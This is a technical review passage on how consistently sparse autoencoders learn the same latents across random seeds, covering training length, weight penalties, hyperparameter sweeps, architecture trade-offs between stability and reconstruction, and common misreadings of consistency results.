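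Learning-rate decay also affects how to interpret checkpoints. A checkpoint at 250 million tokens from a 500-million-token run hasn't gone through any decay, so it may be less consistent across seeds than a run planned to end at 250 million. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this problem by training separate runs for each token budget, which takes much more compute.

### Penalising large weights

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook tested two versions of their penalty on the SAE's weights. The L2 version adds

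λ_w (‖E‖² + ‖D‖²)

to the loss, where E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices. If every decoder vector has length one, the second term is constant, so the penalty acts only on the encoder. The L1 version uses the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares.

The L2 penalty raised agreement among live latents at all four values of k tested on Pythia-70M, from 40 to 320. Their average maximum cosine rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7. But the penalty also kills about 90% of the dictionary. As noted earlier, 1,699 latents survived at k = 40.

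The optimiser may help explain why such a small penalty (λ_w = 0.0001) is so destructive. A TopK latent that is never selected gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so its only gradient comes from the penalty. Adam rescales each gradient by its recent size, so even a tiny penalty would shrink that latent's weights at nearly the full learning rate. If so, lowering λ_w would save fewer latents than one might expect.

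The improvement also starts from an unusually low maximum cosine of 0.32, not far above the roughly 0.18 that random dictionaries of this size would reach. On the same layer of the same model, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reached 0.79 with no weight penalty and half as many latents. About 5,300 of its latents were stable at k = 64, compared with roughly 600 shared latents in the penalised SAE at k = 40. The count for the penalised SAE uses a stricter rule, but that is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference. The unpenalised SAEs of Jedryszek and Crook may have been undertrained, in which case training on more tokens could have improved consistency more than the penalty did.

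Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the L2 penalty works mostly by making the dictionary smaller. Comparing an SAE trained with the penalty to an ordinary SAE of about 1,700 latents would test this, but they left that experiment to future work.

Their results on MNIST suggest that the L1 version deserves more attention. With tied starting weights and decoder vectors of length one, it raised the fraction of all latents that were shared from 1.7% to 14.1%, slightly more than the 12.5% for L2, and almost no latents died. They didn't report agreement between seeds for the L1 version on a language model.

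The L2 penalty also appeared to double the success rate of steering, from 6.3% to 13.0% of attempts. However, the 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 sampled penalised latents because they had no valid explanation, while all 300 unpenalised latents had one. Counting the missing attempts as failures would lower the penalised rate to 8.0%. A weight penalty is therefore worth trying when a small dictionary is acceptable, but it doesn't replace longer training.

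### Telling from checkpoints whether training was long enough

Because the loss levels off too early to be a guide, the most direct check is to compare seeds during training:

1. Train at least three seeds and save checkpoints each time the number of tokens doubles, for example at 125, 250 and 500 million.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the shared fraction for every pair of seeds and count the live latents.
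3. Compare the gain from the last doubling with the spread between pairs. If the gain is much larger than the spread, keep training.
4. On text that none of the SAEs trained on, check whether matched latents fire on the same tokens.

The fourth step matters because a dictionary whose directions have settled may still need more training before its latents behave alike.

A flat curve doesn't always mean that training is complete, because agreement also changes little between checkpoints at the start of an S-curve. If agreement is flat and close to the random baseline, the SAEs may still be at the start of the curve, or k may be far too large, as at k = 256 on Pythia-70M. More tokens will probably add little if agreement is flat well above the baseline.

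An early peak in consistency can also be misleading. When Liu resampled dead latents, the peak was a side effect of the resampling. When choosing where to stop training, it is safer to ignore checkpoints soon after a resampling step and to require that a high score last over several checkpoints.

A researcher with only one seed can compare the run with its own earlier checkpoints. Latents keep their index during training, so they don't need to be matched between checkpoints. If many decoder vectors have turned noticeably since the run had seen half as many tokens, the dictionary hasn't settled. If few have turned, the result is less informative, because a run can settle on directions that no other seed would find. Checkpoints from before the learning rate starts to decay are best, because smaller steps make any dictionary look more settled.

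Early checkpoints are also a poor basis for choosing individual latents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* trained a classifier to predict latents' stability from crowding and five other statistics, using a checkpoint at 50 million tokens. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.94 at that checkpoint but 0.70 on the same SAEs at a billion tokens. A classifier trained at a billion tokens scored 0.87 there, so anyone using these statistics to pick reliable latents should train the classifier on SAEs that have seen about as many tokens as the one they plan to use.

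## Running a sweep and choosing a configuration

SAEs that agree better across seeds often reconstruct the activations less well, so it helps to set a minimum for explained variance before running a sweep. After the sweep, one can discard the configurations below that minimum, choose the most consistent of the rest, and confirm its consistency on new seeds.

### A sweep, step by step

1. Choose the model, layer, text and number of tokens. Use separate random seeds for the initial weights and the order of the data, and change only the first between runs.
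2. Set the lowest explained variance that the planned use can tolerate.
3. Fix the width, then sweep L0 for each architecture, with two or three seeds per setting.
4. For the best one or two settings, train longer until agreement stops rising.
5. Retrain the chosen configuration with new seeds and report the scores of those runs.

The easiest way to keep the data order fixed is to train all the seeds side by side on one stream of activations. This also saves computation, because the language model runs once instead of once per seed. *Beyond SAEs* measured 1.05 microseconds of training per token for a TopK SAE with 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M, so 500 million tokens take about nine minutes, not counting the time to run the language model.

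In Song and colleagues' experience, two or three seeds are enough for a stable mean score, but scores for individual latents need many more. With fewer than 20 other runs to compare against, a latent that is missing from just one falls below the 95% needed to count as stable. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 21 SAEs per layer on GPT-2, so each can be compared with exactly 20 others. Few researchers can train that many for every setting, but it may be feasible for the final one.

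Changing one setting at a time makes the results easy to interpret but can miss interactions between settings. The best L0 can shift with width, so changing the width calls for a new L0 sweep. Even a modest sweep of three architectures, five sparsity levels and three seeds takes 45 runs. Song and colleagues' Pythia-160M sweep had 126 runs, each taking up to two days on one A100 GPU.

The last step matters because the highest of many noisy scores is usually high partly by luck. Song and colleagues reported the same scores they had used to pick each architecture's best setting, so their figures may be slightly too high, especially on Gemma-2-2B, where they used only two seeds.

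For every setting, the record should include six quantities:

| Quantity | How to measure it | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Average number of active latents per token | ReLU and JumpReLU control it only indirectly |
| Explained variance | Formula below | Agreement can rise while reconstruction gets worse |
| Dead latents | Number that never fire on the test text | They lower the mean score |
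| Mean score | Average cosine after one-to-one matching | It summarises the whole dictionary |
| Shared fraction | Share of latents with a match above 0.7 | It estimates how many latents will reappear |
| Random baseline | The same matching applied to random vectors | It shows how much of the mean score is chance |

The first three require text that the SAEs did not train on. *Beyond SAEs* used 20 million tokens for its language models. With a much smaller sample, rare latents would look dead. Explained variance is

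EV = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation and E is the average over tokens. An SAE that always returned x̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

### A worked choice

Gerasimov and colleagues trained three types of SAE on GPT-2, all with a width of 16,384 and nearly the same L0. The last row below gives the chance that none of 20 randomly picked latents is unstable, calculated from each type's share of unstable latents.

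| | ReLU with L1 | JumpReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 62 | 58 | 64 |
| Explained variance | 83.3% | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Unstable latents | 0.3% (about 50) | 3.4% (about 560) | 9.8% (about 1,600) |
| Stable latents | 81.0% | 62.0% | 52.2% |
| Chance of no unstable latent among 20 | 94% | 50% | 13% |

Switching from ReLU to JumpReLU raises explained variance by 5.1 points and adds about 500 unstable latents. Switching from JumpReLU to TopK raises it by only another 0.8 points and adds about 1,000 more unstable latents. JumpReLU is the best compromise of the three for someone with no special requirements.

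For someone who wants to publish a circuit of 20 latents from a single SAE, the last row matters most, and ReLU is the best choice if explaining 83% of the variance is enough. Latents in a real circuit aren't a random sample. They probably fire more often than average, which would improve the odds for all three types but probably wouldn't change their order.

Explained variance matters more when the reconstruction will replace the model's activations. TopK has the highest value in the table, but a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 93 does better, with 90.2% of variance explained and 3.8% unstable. If L0 is free to vary, then for every TopK setting, some other SAE in the study matches or beats it on both explained variance and stability, but with more active latents to interpret on each token.

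HierarchicalTopK suits someone who wants as many stable latents as possible but needs better reconstruction than ReLU gives. At an L0 of 64, it explains 87.6% of the variance, and 71.6% of its latents are stable.

TopK is still reasonable for a researcher who needs a fixed number of active latents and plans to check each important one against other seeds. About 8,600 of its latents are stable, which is plenty to choose from. These shares don't help much in a study of one rare feature, where the extra computation is better used to check whether that feature's latent reappears across seeds.

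These numbers come from one layer of GPT-2. JumpReLU did much worse on Pythia-160M in the comparison by Song and colleagues, so the ranking needs checking on the model being studied.

### Does stability have to cost reconstruction?

Gerasimov and colleagues describe a clear trade-off between stability and reconstruction. Song and colleagues report no strong trade-off, because SAEs with similar reconstruction could differ substantially in PW-MCC. They give no reconstruction figures for their language-model SAEs to support this, and they say a trade-off could appear at other scales or in other training regimes.

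The two statements are largely compatible because they describe different comparisons. Two architectures can reconstruct equally well but differ greatly in stability across seeds, as JumpReLU at an L0 of 93 and TopK at k = 80 do. Within one architecture, allowing more active latents improves reconstruction and usually lowers agreement between seeds.

The second pattern must also be present in Song and colleagues' results for TopK on Pythia-160M. They note that reconstruction keeps improving as k grows, but PW-MCC was highest at the smallest k they tried. Every TopK SAE in that sweep that reconstructed better than the smallest-k SAE therefore had a lower PW-MCC. On Gemma-2-2B, raising k from 20 to 80 improved both measures, and only beyond that did better reconstruction come with lower PW-MCC.

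Some of ReLU's poor reconstruction may come from its activations rather than its dictionary. In the test with 3,072 synthetic features in *Beyond SAEs*, a ReLU SAE explained 66% of the variance and a TopK SAE 81%, although both had learned the true directions almost perfectly. Optimising the activations for each input, with the dictionaries fixed, raised these figures to 89% and 92% and narrowed the gap from about 15 points to less than 4. If the same happened on GPT-2, a researcher could keep the stable ReLU dictionary and recover much of the lost reconstruction by recalculating the activations. Testing this on an existing ReLU SAE would take little compute.

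Two other methods keep both stability and reconstruction high but need more computation. ConSDL, which replaces the encoder with an iterative solver, explained 93% of the variance on Pythia-160M with 12,288 latents and about 110 active. Its average cosine between seeds was 0.81, versus 0.61 for TopK at a similar L0. Its dictionary was about as useful as TopK's for finding labelled concepts. Classifiers using five latents had an average AUROC of 0.78 with ConSDL and 0.80 with TopK.

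The other method pools latents from several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues went through the latents of many TopK SAEs and dropped any with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one they had already kept. They then built a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often and trained it briefly. It reconstructed about as well as an ordinary TopK SAE given the same extra training and had far fewer unstable latents. Scores for probing and automatic explanations rose slightly, but results on two tests of removing a chosen concept got slightly worse.

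The pooled SAE is stable partly because its latents were selected for reappearing across runs. A stricter test would be to build two pooled SAEs from separate sets of runs and compare them. Gerasimov and colleagues also point out that pooling doesn't show that a single training run can avoid the trade-off.

### The most consistent configurations reported

The following scores are among the highest reported for language models.

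| Architecture | Model and layer | Width | L0 | Tokens | Measure | Score | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | GPT-2, layer 9 | 3,072 | about 32 | 500 million | average cosine | 0.91 | *Beyond SAEs* |
| ConSDL | GPT-2, layer 9 | 6,144 | about 64 | 500 million | average cosine | 0.89 | *Beyond SAEs* |
| ReLU with L1 | Pythia-160M, layer 9 | 6,144 | 34 | 500 million | average cosine | 0.89 | *Beyond SAEs* |
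| TopK | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 16,384 | 20 | 500 million | average cosine (PW-MCC) | 0.82 | Song and colleagues |
| TopK | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | 80 | 500 million | average cosine (PW-MCC) | 0.79 | Song and colleagues |
| ReLU with L1 | GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | 62 | 1 billion | latents found in at least 95% of other runs | 81% | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| HierarchicalTopK | GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | 64 | 1 billion | latents found in at least 95% of other runs | 72% | Gerasimov and colleagues |
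| TopK | Pythia-160M | 12,288 | 64 | 1 billion | latents found in both other runs | 67% | *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* |

An average cosine of 0.82 is not comparable with a stable share of 81%. The two kinds of stable share aren't comparable either, because a latent qualifies as stable more easily when it is compared with only two other runs.

Even scores on the same measure require careful comparison when the SAEs differ in width. The SAE at the top of the table has only 3,072 latents in total, fewer than the about 13,300 stable latents in the ReLU SAE of Gerasimov and colleagues.

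The table suggests starting with a ReLU SAE of modest width and an L0 of about 30 to 60, as long as few of its latents die. If many die, as happened at larger widths in *Beyond SAEs*, TopK with a small k is a safer choice.

### Results that are easy to misread

When runs agree closely but reconstruct poorly, k may be too small, so that every run merges the same features, or an L1 penalty may have shrunk the activations. Recalculating the activations with the dictionary fixed helps to distinguish the two. If explained variance rises sharply at the same L0, shrinkage is the more likely cause. If it barely changes, the SAE probably needs more active latents.

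The control experiment with a randomly initialised GPT-2 showed that good explanations of latents are not evidence of agreement across seeds. Random weights still pass on information about the input, so a latent can respond to a particular word and be easy to describe even though the model has learned nothing.

The scoring method also makes high scores easy to get. A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the explanation and predicts whether the latent fires in each of 14 passages. Gerasimov and colleagues say they chose 12 of the 14 because the latent fires in them, so a model that always answered yes would score about 0.86. A better check is to compare autoencoders trained with different seeds on a randomly initialised copy of the model being studied. If latents reappear across seeds about as often there as on the trained model, the agreement is weak evidence about what the trained model has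 learned.

Switching off unstable latents reduces reconstruction quality only slightly, which can make them look dispensable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' masking experiment, stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, but there were enough unstable latents that they accounted for about 1.6 times as many activations as the stable ones. Removing the unstable latents also damaged GPT-2's next-token predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

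At those rates, only about 3 of the 64 latents active on an average token are unstable, although unstable latents make up a tenth of the dictionary. But a latent that matters only in rare contexts has little effect on an average over ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't show that any particular unstable latent is unimportant.

Disagreement between seeds is easy to misread as well. *PhysSAE* trained SAEs with 512 latents on networks that solve physics equations, and the average cosine between matched latents was only 0.35. Only 1.5% of latents had a match above 0.7. The paper attributes this to sparse coding having many equally valid solutions, but its settings made agreement unlikely:

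- Random vectors would score nearly as high. For 512 vectors in 128 dimensions, the formula for the random baseline gives about 0.31.
- Between 77 and 141 latents were active on each input. Half the activation dimension is 64, so no dictionary could meet the condition for uniqueness at that L0.
- With 16,000 training points, batches of 8,192 and 600 passes over the data, each SAE received only about 1,200 updates. The main language-model studies used over 100,000.

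*PhysSAE* nevertheless reports a causal result that it describes as stable. For each physical quantity, such as the steepness of a wave, it found the latent whose activity followed that quantity most closely and removed that latent's contribution from the network. On average, 80% of the resulting change in the output fell within 32% of the grid of points in space and time, compared with 59% of the grid for principal components, a standard decomposition without sparsity.

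Such a result can hold across dictionaries because it only requires each one to contain some latent with a similarly concentrated effect, not the same latent. This requirement seems easy to meet here. On four of the six equations, control latents with similar average activity had more concentrated effects than the latents chosen to match a physical quantity. The result may therefore be a property of sparse latents in general.

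The paper also doesn't test whether the result holds across SAE seeds. Each network had three SAEs, but only the first was used to choose the latents, so the paper's claim of stability is about different seeds of the physics network. It claims that the concentration varied by less than 0.05 on four equations, but the main results list spreads of 0.11 to 0.33. A researcher making a similar causal claim should repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of latent, on every SAE seed.

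### Changing the training text

The agreement scores above compare SAEs trained on the same text, and changing the text can matter more than changing the seed. An informal study of 73 SAEs on GPT-2, published as a forum post, compared the two effects by counting the latents whose nearest neighbour in another SAE passed a similarity threshold. The table gives its results for SAEs with 12,288 latents on layer 8. OpenWebText, RedPajama and the Pile are broad collections of text, while TinyStories contains simple children's stories.

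| What changed | Latents with a match |
|---|---|
| Text, from TinyStories to RedPajama | 6% |
| Text, from OpenWebText to RedPajama | 24% |
| Text, from the Pile to RedPajama | 29% |
| Sparsity, from k = 16 to k = 64 | 43% on OpenWebText, 33% on TinyStories |
| Architecture (TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU) | 54–60% on OpenWebText, 43–45% on TinyStories |
| Seed | 55% on OpenWebText, 56% on TinyStories |

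Even between SAEs trained on the Pile and RedPajama, both broad collections of text, the share of matching latents was about half the share between SAEs with different seeds. The Pile and RedPajama SAEs also shared a seed, which should have raised their match, so the study may understate the effect of the text. Architecture had about the same effect as the seed on OpenWebText and a larger effect than the seed on TinyStories.

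On OpenWebText, 89% of the latents in an SAE with 3,072 latents had a match in an SAE with 12,288, but only 26% of the larger SAE's latents had a match in the smaller one. This difference is mostly because the smaller SAE has only a quarter as many latents. Between seeds, the share of latents with a match fell from 83% at the smaller width to 55% at the larger.

The study used one small model, and its author lacked the budget to train every SAE to convergence. Only about 70% of latents matched between 100 million and 400 million tokens of training, so some of the differences between texts may come from stopping early. Much of the effect is probably still real, because the seed comparison had the same problem and its match was much higher.

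The SAEs reconstructed activations from each other's datasets reasonably well, so measuring reconstruction did little to reveal these differences. Anyone who expects other labs to find the same features should therefore train the final configuration at least once on different text. The share of latents that reappear in that run is a better estimate of how many another lab would find than the consistency score between seeds.
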